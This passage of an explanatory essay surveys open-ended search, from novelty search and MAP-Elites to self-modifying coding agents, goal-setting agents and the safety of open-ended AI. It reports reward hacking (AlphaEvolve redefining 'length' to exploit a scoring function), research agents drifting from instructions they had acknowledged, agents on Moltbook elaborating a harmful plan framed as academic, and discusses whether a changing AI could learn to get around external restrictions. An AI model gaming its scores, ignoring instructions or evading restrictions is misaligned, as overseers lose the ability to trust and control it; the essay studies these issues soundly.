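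A better objection is that Picbreeder's users weren't looking for the skull, and thousands of other pictures would have pleased them as much. Someone who deals herself thirteen cards gets a hand that had about one chance in 635 billion of coming up. She could deal for the rest of her life without seeing it again, whether or not she wanted it. To show that having a target made the skull harder to find, we would need to know how often users with no target would find it a second time, which is presumably almost never. Woolley and Stanley accept that the skull turned up only once. They suggest judging a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things, not by whether it can repeat one of them. That standard is reasonable for Picbreeder, but a search for one particular picture was bound to fail it.

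It isn't clear why the successful runs produced such bloated networks. The networks that matched the Crescent averaged about 20 functions, while the original had 7. Woolley and Stanley think that rewarding resemblance encourages the program to patch the picture piece by piece. But NEAT keeps adding parts as it runs, so a run of 3,500 generations would probably end with a bigger network than a run of 12 anyway.

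Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, have since made a comparison that avoids this problem. They rearranged the skull's network into regular layers, gave it new random connection strengths, and trained it to draw the skull by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the strengths to reduce the error. The copy looked the same as the original. So a program can reach the skull as a target after all, although gradient descent failed on the networks in their original Picbreeder form.

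The two skulls came from very different networks. The bred network established the symmetry of the face early and reused it for both sides. Changing a single connection could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appeared only in the last layer, and changing any connection distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large AI models are similarly disordered inside, which could make it harder for them to build on what they have learned.

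It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from having a target, because the bred network also started small and people chose its ancestors by eye. Kumar and colleagues allow that gradient descent might produce tidier networks if someone used it to look for novelty. But their result is a reason to care how a search arrived at its answer, particularly for someone who wants to go on from the skull to other faces.

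### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search keeps any new candidate, however bad it is. Quality-diversity search also compares candidates by quality, but only with others that behave similarly. According to a definition quoted in *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018), its goal is a collection of candidates as varied as possible, each performing as well as possible.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple algorithm of this kind called MAP-Elites. Suppose an engineer wants fast robots. She takes speed as her measure of quality, and height and weight as the differences that interest her. She divides height and weight into ranges, which gives her a grid with a cell for short, light robots, another for tall, light ones, and so on. The program then works as follows:

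1. It makes some robots at random, measures them and puts each in its cell. If several belong in one cell, it keeps the fastest.
2. It picks one of the filled cells at random and makes a mutated copy of the robot there.
3. It measures the copy's speed, height and weight.
4. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a slower robot, the copy goes in. Otherwise the program discards the copy.
5. It goes back to step 2 and continues until it runs out of time or has filled enough cells.

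Suppose the engineer has only four cells, one for each combination of short or tall and light or heavy. A short, light robot runs at 3 metres per second, a tall, heavy one runs at 1, and the other two cells are empty. A mutated copy of the short robot is tall and light and runs at only 0.5. A search for speed alone would discard it, but MAP-Elites keeps it because its cell is empty. Later, a mutated copy of this slow robot is tall and heavy and runs at 4, which makes it the fastest robot so far.

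Mouret and Clune call this goal switching. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than a separate search for that cell did. Their own paper was an early draft, and they warned that its data were preliminary.

Work on MAP-Elites also suggests a different explanation for the Picbreeder failures. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) returned to the problem of recreating pictures that users had bred. Quality-diversity search matched the pictures far better than a search that rewarded resemblance alone. Both searches had a target, so the failures in 2011 seem to have come less from the target itself than from discarding pictures that didn't yet look like it.

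*Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) points out, however, that researchers have mostly compared quality-diversity search with methods that optimize a single objective. Few have compared it with methods that optimize several objectives at once, which can also keep a candidate that is poor in one respect and good in another. Until more researchers make this second comparison, it will be hard to know how much of the benefit comes from the grid.

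### Is this just random search?

Doncieux and colleagues (2019), in *Novelty search*, argue that in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random search in the behaviour space, where every behaviour is equally likely to be chosen. This doesn't debunk novelty search because, as they point out, a program can't choose behaviours directly. It can only make controllers and see how they behave.

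Suppose a maze has ten rooms, and out of every 1,000 random controllers, 991 leave the robot in the first room and one leaves it in each of the others. A program that tried controllers at random would reach the last room once in 1,000 attempts, but one that sampled the rooms evenly would reach it once in 10. Novelty search needs a lot of computation to get from random sampling to anything like even sampling. The same reasoning helps explain why it failed when the maze was no longer enclosed. If the space outside is unlimited, an even sample of finishing places will hardly ever include the goal.

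*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) reports that novelty search, besides sampling behaviours evenly, produces evolvable candidates, meaning ones whose mutated copies spread widely and evenly over the possible behaviours. In the paper's experiments, the search kept producing them long after it had reached the edges of the behaviour space. Two programs could visit the same rooms equally often, but the one with more evolvable robots would be better placed if the goal moved.

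Critics can also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, these show that all search algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems, provided they never try the same candidate twice. For example, if there are three behaviours, each of which either solves the problem or doesn't, there are eight possible problems. Any search that tries two different behaviours will find a solution in six of the eight, whichever two it tries and however it uses the first result to choose the second. By this measure, neither novelty search nor following an objective has a general advantage.

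The condition about repeats helps novelty search a little. A search that tried A twice would succeed in only four of the eight problems, and novelty search discourages such repeats. But going through the behaviours in alphabetical order would avoid them just as well, if anyone knew how to produce each behaviour on demand. More importantly, people don't face all possible problems equally often. Real mazes have walls, and a robot that can reach the end of a corridor is usually a good starting point for one that can turn the corner. The theorems refute only the claim that novelty search is best for everything, and Lehman and Stanley say that it is "not a panacea".

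### Who decides what is interesting?

Lehman and Stanley admit that novelty alone soon bores people. Long after one robot has reached the goal, the maze program can keep making robots that stop in slightly different places, which would bore anyone watching. On Picbreeder, the users kept the results interesting. A critic might say this reintroduces an objective, since the users were searching for interesting pictures and succeeded because they were good at recognising them.

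The critic is right that these searches have objectives in a broad sense, since "be as different as possible" is one, and a program can pursue it as narrowly as any other. But Lehman and Stanley's argument is about objectives that describe where the search should end up. The user who picked the dish that led to the skull liked it for itself and didn't judge it by how much it looked like a skull, so she could keep a stepping stone to something she had never thought of.

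Taste can also mislead a search. If every Picbreeder user had wanted animals, someone would have discarded the dish, and no one would have reached the skull. Woolley and Stanley mention that people who came to the site wanting a particular picture often found it frustrating. It probably helped that many users with different tastes could build on one another's pictures, whereas the biologist has only her own taste. But unlike a fitness function, she can notice when a bad score looks promising, so the failures of fitness functions are weak evidence about whether funders should give scientists targets.

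### Archives of programs

Researchers now search for computer programs by keeping archives of varied candidates. Random changes usually break a program, so these systems use a language model to write the changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions an early example, Evolution through Large Models, by Lehman and colleagues, which used models trained on code.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps a varied database of programs, partly modelled on MAP-Elites. It gives some of them to language models to improve, and scores the results with automatic tests. Its users still choose the objective, such as multiplying two matrices in as few steps as possible, and the variety is meant to help reach it. When DeepMind's researchers gave the models the same starting program every time, the results were worse, but this change removed both the variety and the chance to build on earlier improvements.

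Tests of novelty search have given mixed results on how much an archive matters. When Lehman and Stanley limited their archive to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, the program solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, about as quickly as before. Other researchers have used no archive and compared candidates only with the current population. *BR-NS* (2021) interprets their results as suggesting that archives make the search more reliable and spread it more evenly over the behaviour space.

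An archive seems to matter more when the candidates modify themselves. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would increase its expected utility. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that relies on tests instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. At each step it selects some agents as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents on coding tasks and adds those that still work to the archive.

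Over a run, the best agent's score on a set of software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. A version with no archive, which always modified the most recent agent, did much worse. An agent that damages its own ability to edit code passes the damage on to its successors, and without an archive there is no earlier agent to go back to.

The problems came from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, rated it as flawed in September 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that AI models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions and that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. These flaws cast more doubt on the scores than on the comparison, because both versions were scored on the same tests. But the Darwin Gödel Machine also uses its scores to choose parents,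 so a faulty test can affect which agents have descendants.

Even an accurate score might not identify the right parents, since an agent that is good at fixing software could still be bad at producing better agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. In effect, it tries to measure how good a stepping stone each agent is. It can't do this well until an agent has some descendants, so it has to use part of its search on agents that may not lead to better ones.

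The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can change their own code, but not the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive. Hyperagents, a 2026 system by some of the same researchers, also lets agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls such systems "fully open-ended". That seems too strong if people still choose the tasks used to judge whether a change is an improvement.

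## AI agents that choose or refine their own goals

Hyperagents can change how they modify themselves, but people still choose the tasks used to judge whether a change was an improvement. In other systems, the agent chooses its own tasks. The designer supplies a way to generate goals and a rule for picking among them, without knowing which goals the agent will pursue.

### Goals that nobody listed

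A designer can do this by giving the agent a formula with a gap in it. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, describe a wheeled robot that shares a room with a ball. After each attempt, the robot measures how far the ball has moved and in which direction. A goal is a target movement of the ball, and one way to score an attempt is

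R = e^(−d²)

where d is the distance between the target movement and the actual one. The score is 1 if the two are the same and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The robot makes up a new goal by filling in a new target, and it never runs out of targets.

Suppose the target is two metres to the right and the ball goes one metre to the left. Then d is 3 and the score is e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001. But the same push would have scored 1 if the target had been one metre to the left, so the robot now knows how to move the ball there. It records every attempt and can score old ones against any goal it makes up later. Like Buchner, it can benefit from a result it wasn't looking for, but only if the result is a movement of the ball. It couldn't make use of knocking plaster off the wall, for example, because all its goals are about the ball.

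The designer needn't know which goals are possible. The robot might try to move the ball 100 metres in a room 10 metres wide, and it can't tell beforehand that this is impossible, so it needs a rule for deciding which goals to practise more.

### Practising where progress is fastest

One such rule is to favour goals at which the agent is improving. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) traces the idea of learning progress to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 and by Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer in 2003. Early versions favoured situations in which the agent's predictions were improving. Adrien Baranes and Oudeyer later applied the idea to goals, so that what counted was how fast the agent got better at achieving them. An agent that explores in this way repeats the following steps:

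1. It picks a goal, usually one at which it has lately improved.
2. It tries the behaviour that has come closest to that goal so far, often with some variation.
3. It records what happened and scores the attempt.
4. It works out how much its competence at the goal has changed.
5. It uses the record to improve at other goals too, then picks again.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, measure competence by the agent's success rate and define its absolute learning progress on a goal g as

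ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_before(g)|

where C_before is its competence some fixed number of updates ago. Their agent picks goals in proportion to this number, except for a share of its practice in which it picks at random. That share falls from the whole of its practice at the start of training to a fifth later on.

Suppose the robot has three goals. It can already roll the ball to the near wall and is learning to roll it into a corner. The third goal is on the far side of a locked door.

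| Goal | Success before | Success now | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near wall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 6.7% |
| Corner | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 86.7% |
| Behind the door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |

The corner gets all of the four-fifths that depends on progress, and the three goals split the remaining fifth equally. A rule that favoured success would keep the robot at the near wall, and one that favoured failure would keep it at the door. A rule that favoured medium difficulty would also send the robot to the corner, but if a goal were decided by a coin toss, the robot could keep trying it forever. A rule based on progress would eventually drop that goal, because the robot can't get better at tossing coins.

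Taking the absolute value lets the agent respond to forgetting. If its success at the near wall had fallen from 0.9 to 0.7, that goal would score 0.2 and get two-fifths of the practice that depends on progress, and the corner would get the rest.

Forestier and colleagues tested goal exploration on a real robot arm with two joysticks in front of it. One joystick controlled a second robot, which could hit a tennis ball, and the ball's movements changed some lights and sounds. The other joystick did nothing. Some other objects were out of the arm's reach, and two moved at random whatever it did. Nobody gave the robot a target or told it that a joystick was a tool. The researchers report that it progressed from simple to more complex skills, including using one tool to work another, and that practising several kinds of goal can be more efficient than practising only the hardest. Like novelty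 search, it could make useful intermediate discoveries without knowing what they would lead to.

### Where learning progress misleads

The goal behind the door shows the rule's main weakness. The robot makes no progress on that goal whether the door is permanently locked or would open once the robot learned to turn a handle, and it can find out which is true only through its random choices.

These choices can be very inefficient. Gaven and colleagues trained a small language model to play a text game in which it could pick up objects, grow plants, feed the plants to herbivores and raise carnivores. Each goal combined an instruction with a starting scene, which gave about 20 million goals, most of them impossible because the scene lacked something the instruction needed. The main experiment used 25,000 goals, of which 80 per cent were impossible and only 0.1 per cent, or about 25, involved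 carnivores. If the agent makes a fifth of its choices at random, those random choices will produce a carnivore goal about once in 5,000 attempts, or about 100 times in a training run of 500,000. Many of those will come before the agent has learned to raise herbivores for a carnivore to eat.

Progress is also hard to measure. Suppose the agent succeeds at some goal half the time by pure luck, and estimates its success rate from ten tries. Two such estimates will differ by about 0.18 on average, even though its true success rate hasn't changed. That is more than half of the robot's real progress with the corner, and because the formula takes absolute values, the errors don't cancel out. A thousand tries would reduce the average difference to about 0.02, but a thousand tries at each of 25,000 goals would take 25 million attempts, fifty times as many as the whole training run.

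Gaven and colleagues avoid most of this work by training a second copy of the language model to predict, from the wording of a goal, whether the agent will succeed. When the agent learns to grow one plant, its predicted success with similar plants also rises. This was the only method to reach 90 per cent success on every type of goal without people sorting the goals into groups first. A method that used such groups learned faster, mainly because the researchers had put all the impossible goals together, so the agent could easily avoid them. Someone exploring an unknown subject couldn't have this big advantage.

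Even perfectly measured progress wouldn't show that a goal was worth pursuing. The biologist could spend her month learning to make froth exactly three centimetres deep, improving steadily, and then do the same for other depths.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

*OMNI* (2023) addresses this problem by using a language model to judge which learnable tasks are also interesting. Nobody has a good formula for what makes a task interesting, but the hope is that language models have learned people's sense of it from the enormous amount of human writing they were trained on.

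In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model also makes up the tasks and writes the code for the environment in which the agent will practise each one. The system then looks up the most similar tasks in its archive, and a model judges whether the new one is interesting compared with them, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile. This check is useful because a model can't consider the whole archive while making up a task, and because judging an idea is often easier than having a good one. *OMNI-EPIC* compares this step to a researcher checking the literature before publishing.

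A language model used as a judge like this would probably reject a result with four centimetres of froth if the archive already had one with three. But its judgments also reflect the preferences of the people whose writing it learned from, who described odd results that led to something further and mostly left out the ones they discarded. Developers usually train the model further on what raters like, which adds the raters' preferences.

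It may also have learned what experts think isn't worth trying. In the early 1980s, a model trained on medical textbooks would have learned that the stomach was sterile, and might well have rated growing bacteria from stomach samples as not worth the effort. Simon's program KEKADA was less exposed to this danger, because it compared results with its own predictions and didn't have to judge whether they were interesting. Another risk is that, if every system consults the same few models, a task those models rate as uninteresting may never be reconsidered. On Picbreeder, by contrast, a picture that bored most users could survive if one person liked it.

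### A definition of open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended for a given observer exactly when it produces a sequence of artifacts that is novel to her and that she can learn from. An artifact could be an aircraft design, a scientific paper or the latest version of a game-playing program. The definition doesn't mention interest.

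Suppose an observer has seen the first t artifacts and uses them to predict a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of her prediction and E for the average over chance. The system is novel if, for every t and every T later than t, there is some T′ later than T with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

So if she stopped learning now, there would always be something further ahead that she would predict less well. The system is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

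E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The more artifacts she has seen, the better she predicts any particular future one. The table lists some errors that fit both conditions.

| Artifacts seen | Error on the 4th | Error on the 5th | Error on the 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors grow along each row, which is novelty, and shrink down each column, which is learnability.

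A television showing random noise doesn't meet the definition because the noise isn't novel. The observer soon learns that every dot is equally likely to be light or dark, and from then on her expected error is the same for every frame, so later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to some arbitrary new kind of picture, it may surprise her every time, but it isn't learnable because the earlier pictures don't help her predict the next one. The definition improves on the biologist's test of "anything I did not expect", which both televisions would pass.

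A fixed curriculum does better for a while. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading Wikipedia from the easiest articles to the hardest. The later articles are hard to predict from the early ones, and each one she reads helps with the next. Eventually her memory fills up. Once she forgets what a derivative is, that article no longer helps her learn the rest of calculus, and learnability fails. If she reads only about a narrow subject, she may understand every article but run out of novelty. Strictly, no finite list can satisfy the novelty condition, because nothing comes after the last item. They therefore allow a system to be open-ended up to some time horizon, which they estimate at about a month of training for AdA, an agent that practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. By the same reasoning, a language model trained on a fixed set of data isn't open-ended for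 an observer who can model that data.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. In one of the paper's examples, a system designs a series of aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and an alien who knows all about flight finds nothing new in them, so the system is open-ended only for an observer in between, such as an engineering student. The observer's interests determine how she measures her prediction errors. For example, a student reading a laboratory's papers would count errors in predicting their methods but not their fonts.

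But Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix this measure in advance, without any knowledge of the system. This is reasonable, because otherwise she could ignore what the system produces and grade it on something she made up. The requirement is awkward for the biologist, though, who didn't know whether to care about cloudiness or froth until she had seen her extract. She could measure her error on every feature at once, but then a system that kept producing new and learnable fonts might qualify as open-ended. She can use the definition to judge whether she keeps learning from a system by a standard she already has, but it doesn't cover the case in which she learns a new standard from what she sees.

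### An agent that sets its own tasks

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had a language model choose its own goals simply by asking it to. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and let it run code and read and write files. In each run, the model read any message from the user, wrote itself a task, tried to carry it out and saved a summary to a file it could consult in later runs. Its standing instructions were to be curious and explore.

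The agent followed detailed instructions well, even over many steps and several files. It also solved the tasks it set itself, but those tasks were unoriginal. Left alone for several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter and several programs that checked for square numbers. These are standard exercises for people learning to program, and the model had presumably seen thousands of them in training. When its instructions encouraged it to explore, it often got stuck rereading the same files.

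The agent sometimes saved the result of a task but not the task itself, then set itself the same task in the next run. Nachkov and colleagues got the most variety when they told it to save the task, what it had done and the result. When users asked for something newer, the agent took account of the request in its next task. But it didn't save the request, so the request was lost by the run after that.

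Bratman would expect an intention to last long enough to constrain later plans, but this agent's preference for novelty soon faded. Nachkov and colleagues report only their observations, without counts, and larger models may well do better. They also note that the model's developers hadn't trained it to set tasks, and they expect such training to help. Even so, the failures suggest that an agent with an open-ended intention needs to remember what it has tried and why it stopped, or it can't tell a new goal from an old one.

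### Mathematicians and their scoring functions

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied people who revised their goals while a machine searched. They gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models and an archive to improve programs. Over three months, the mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own problems, and several published papers on their findings.

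To start an experiment, a mathematician needs a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluation function that scores each new program. An AI assistant drafted all three from a short description, and most of the mathematicians started with something rough that they expected to correct. They ran quick tests, launched short experiments, looked at the results and changed the set-up before committing to a run of several days. Bäuerle and colleagues call this "intentmaking", meaning discovering, framing and refining a problem by interacting with an AI system. It alternates with "sensemaking", or working out what the results mean.

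One mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of flat cuts) as possible. AlphaEvolve soon matched the easy answer but then stalled, because a program that almost succeeded with one fewer cut scored no better than one that failed badly. He asked whether programs could get partial credit. The obvious method was to count the edges cut, but he warned that cutting 99 per cent of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through imperfect solutions while complete ones still scored higher.

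Others found that AlphaEvolve had exploited a mistake in their scoring. One program got a high score by defining a new kind of list and changing what "length" meant for it. The tool included an AI critic that looked for known loopholes before an experiment began, but new ones still turned up during the search.

In both examples, the mathematicians seem to have been learning to express their intentions rather than making them up, because their aims hardly changed. One wanted every edge cut both before and after he talked to the team, and nobody who saw the redefined list wondered whether it was what they had wanted all along. They recognised a wrong result at once, which suggests that their intentions were clear even though their evaluation functions weren't. These cases fit Hampshire's person who misdescribes what he intends better than Dyck's agent, who can't yet represent her problem.

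Some of the evidence does support the stronger reading. One participant chose not to think long about what he wanted because he thought it would be easier to correct the assistant's guess. Another let an experiment continue after it had produced a good result, in case a simpler solution emerged, so he wanted more than a high score. Bäuerle and colleagues also distinguish learning about the mathematics from learning how AlphaEvolve behaves, though a mathematician will often be doing both. They don't report how many of the 2,300 experiments changed the question and how many only repaired the scoring, though those figures would help.

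Their study has no comparison group, and most of its evidence comes from interviews, messages and logs. The researchers work for the company that built the system, and the mathematicians could ask its developers for help and had no strict limits on computing. The results are good evidence that people need to revise what they ask of such a system, but they can't show how much the new interface helped.

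### Agents with an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents handle a research question when nobody is there to revise it. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, further money for experiments and free use of the internet. It was supposed to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference, and one of the original paper's authors then reviewed the result.

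The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the original researchers' starting hypotheses. Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up their best ideas too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent looking for a detector tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It spent the remaining 110 hours arguing that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". A denial can be a good answer to a question that presupposes something false, as when the biologist discovers that her tube was dirty. But she would need to examine the tube to know that, and the agent had no such evidence, since six failed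 attempts don't show that a seventh would fail.

The agents quickly gave up their hypotheses but kept their projects. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers weren't good enough, and raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later. The agents added caveats, narrowed their claims and ran more checks, but neither reconsidered its project or started over. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

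A simple learning-progress rule might have helped with the second mistake, because an agent that practised where it was improving would have detected that its reviews weren't getting better. Such an agent could easily have made the first mistake too, since a few failed attempts look the same whether an idea is bad or only difficult. But it would at least have gone back to some of the abandoned ideas at random.

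Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent found a better set of data, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and also failed to produce anything new. This makes it less likely that one badly designed set-up explains the result. The experiments still cover only two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to compare them with. The agents also had to submit a paper, so an agent with no good result couldn't simply say so. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some leading members of their team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or merely stuck to an early conclusion.

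Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. Quite late on, one agent ran a fair test against a rival method and had to withdraw its main claim.

### Whose intention is it?

One way to tell who holds an open-ended intention is to see who can change the search if it turns out to be aimed at the wrong thing. Forestier and colleagues' robot can drop a goal, but it can't decide that the ball's movements were the wrong thing to pursue. Each of its goals is definite while it lasts, but the designers hold the open-ended intention that the robot should learn whatever it can with these objects. The robot fills in the details of their plan. Adding a language model as a judge brings in other people's tastes, but those people had no intentions about this robot.

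The agent that set its own tasks had more freedom, because it could choose any task that can be put into words. But its curiosity came from the designers' instructions, and it forgot the users' wishes almost immediately. If anything in the system preserved an intention between runs, it was those instructions and a file of notes, which the agent kept badly.

With AlphaEvolve, the mathematicians clearly hold the intention that guides the search. During a run, the system pursues whatever the evaluation function rewards, and only a person can see that redefining "length" is cheating. The intention isn't joint just because neither would have found the results alone. A biologist and her microscope also find things that neither would find alone, and the intention is entirely hers. Bäuerle and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve to an electron microscope. A mathematician would more plausibly share an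 intention with a system that could tell her she was asking the wrong question, and then keep working on the new one they agreed on.

Kirgis and colleagues' agents came closest to holding an open-ended intention. They had a question, worked on it for days, chose their own means and could change direction. One changed its aim from finding a detector to arguing that there wasn't one. However, the agents gradually stopped following instructions they had acknowledged at the start, including how long to explore and how many pages to write. Friedman's inquirer would have had to keep her intention unless she had a reason to give it up. If these agents had such intentions, they were unstable. The people who gave them the questions also had to judge whether the answers were any good.

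## Keeping an open-ended search within limits

Suppose the biologist's safety officer asks her for a list of results she must not produce. She can list toxins, infectious viruses and bacteria that antibiotics don't kill. But she can't list results she is unable to describe, and if any of those would be harmful, her list is incomplete. Adding "anything else harmful" would complete it, but as with "my nephew's favourite thing to play with", she could be holding the thing described and not know it.

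The list is still worth having, since it may stop her from making the things it names. Its incompleteness doesn't show that her search is dangerous, because the missing results may all be harmless, but she can't tell from the list whether they are.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, describe the same problem for AI systems that keep producing new things. They write the estimated risk of a future product A as

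R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm it would do, E is the average over what might happen, and M_t is what an observer can predict from everything she has seen up to time t. A is acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no higher than some threshold. On their definition, certifying safety fails when one future product is below the threshold and a later one is above it.

This definition leaves out the worst case. The observer makes both estimates at time t, so she already thinks the later product is too risky and can stop the search before it reaches that product. The products missing from the biologist's list are ones she would rate as safe today, if she thought of them at all, and as dangerous only after seeing what they do.

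### When the search changes the searcher

The AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued in 2023 that people will find it especially hard to predict what an AI system will do if its discoveries change how it thinks. He calls any structure that is new to a mind "novelty", and distinguishes two kinds. Endosystemic novelty, such as a new word or the skill of opening a car door, fits into the mind in much the same way as what is already there. Diasystemic novelty changes how the mind works throughout. His example is a habit of investigating boundaries, which the mind applies automatically in many contexts.

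He calls a structure "hand-holdable" if people can easily enough make it safe for a mind to discover and use it. Some structures qualify because little depends on them, such as facts about an obscure species of grass, provided the grass isn't a source of some potent toxin. Others qualify because people fully understand them, such as the idea of a coffee cup. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and similar games, qualifies because it does nothing else, although nobody understands exactly why it makes a particular move. Science doesn't qualify on this ground, because scientists keep changing how they think to describe an ever wider range of things.

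Benson-Tilsen admits that this idea isn't very clear or refined. One difficulty is that hand-holdability may belong only to whole minds. If someone could build a nuclear weapon from spare junk in a garage, each idea involved might be harmless by itself, but nobody knows how to enforce a ban on weapons that easy to make. He also calls his distinction between the two kinds of novelty unrefined, because a concept can belong to either kind depending on how the mind uses it.

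Benson-Tilsen compares a growing mind to Neurath's ship, which its sailors have to rebuild while it is at sea. An overseer may have predicted the mind's effects correctly last month, but the parts her prediction relied on may have changed since. Even a part that hasn't changed may behave differently, as a piece of computer code can when someone changes a function it calls. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that a mind that gains a lot of understanding will probably come to have large effects on the world, partly because it has to investigate new things by itself. In his view, existing ideas about values and agency don't explain what determines the direction of those effects.

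People may be able to control what they can't understand, as several of his own examples show. An observer can expect Garry Kasparov to win a game of chess without being able to predict his moves. If a search has a single answer that anyone can check, and it outputs nothing else, people can ignore how the search found it. The chemist could let a machine she didn't understand choose her next compound, and she would still test the compound on her dish. The garage weapon shows that understanding doesn't guarantee control, since people could understand every step of building one and still be unable to stop each other.

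A lack of understanding implies a lack of control only if the overseer's control depends on predicting what the mind will do and nothing outside the mind limits its effects. Both could be true of an AI system that keeps changing and has unrestricted internet access. Benson-Tilsen gives a good reason not to trust an earlier examination of a changing system, but a weaker reason to distrust external restrictions on it, unless the system might learn to get around them.

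### Creativity and control

The designer of an open-ended search has only indirect control over what it produces. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what the designer wants (her ideal objective), what the search rewards (its explicit incentives) and what the resulting agents pursue (their agent incentives). In an ordinary search, the first two are nearly the same. For example, someone who wants an accurate program rewards accuracy. The designer of an open-ended search instead rewards one thing, guessing that this will lead to something else she wants.

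Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution as an example, treating it for the sake of argument as a search for beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and produced people who enjoy sex but use birth control. They think people are better for not devoting themselves to reproduction, since people who did would have no use for much of what we value, such as justice. So requiring agents to pursue exactly what the search rewarded could rule out some of the best results along with the worst.

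Ecoffet and colleagues also imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency tells them what to work on and restricts what they can tell each other. The first society might also share better ways to make weapons, and the second would probably make little progress. Ecoffet and colleagues don't say how much control would be best, and they offer "few confident recommendations". Their biological examples don't show this either. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to deal with another problem caused ecological havoc without solving it.

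Sheth and colleagues go further and claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two always makes the third worse. Their main example is OpenClaw, an AI agent whose users share add-on skills. It reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, and its registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This shows that an insecure system can grow quickly, but not that better security would necessarily have slowed its growth.

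Evidence is mixed on whether agents become less safe as they change themselves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and that others introduced security flaws through tools they had made or reused. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports similar problems with memory and tools, but no loss of safety when agents modified themselves while interacting on Moltbook, an online community of AI agents. The Moltbook test covered only a few open-source models.

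*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that isolated societies of such agents will inevitably drift away from their safety constraints, because disorder tends to increase. In one case it describes, some agents agreed to a harmful plan by treating it as an academic exercise, and added details to it. One case can show that drift happens, but not that it is inevitable. The principle about disorder doesn't show that either, since it doesn't predict which constraints agents will drop, or when.

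### When an old check expires

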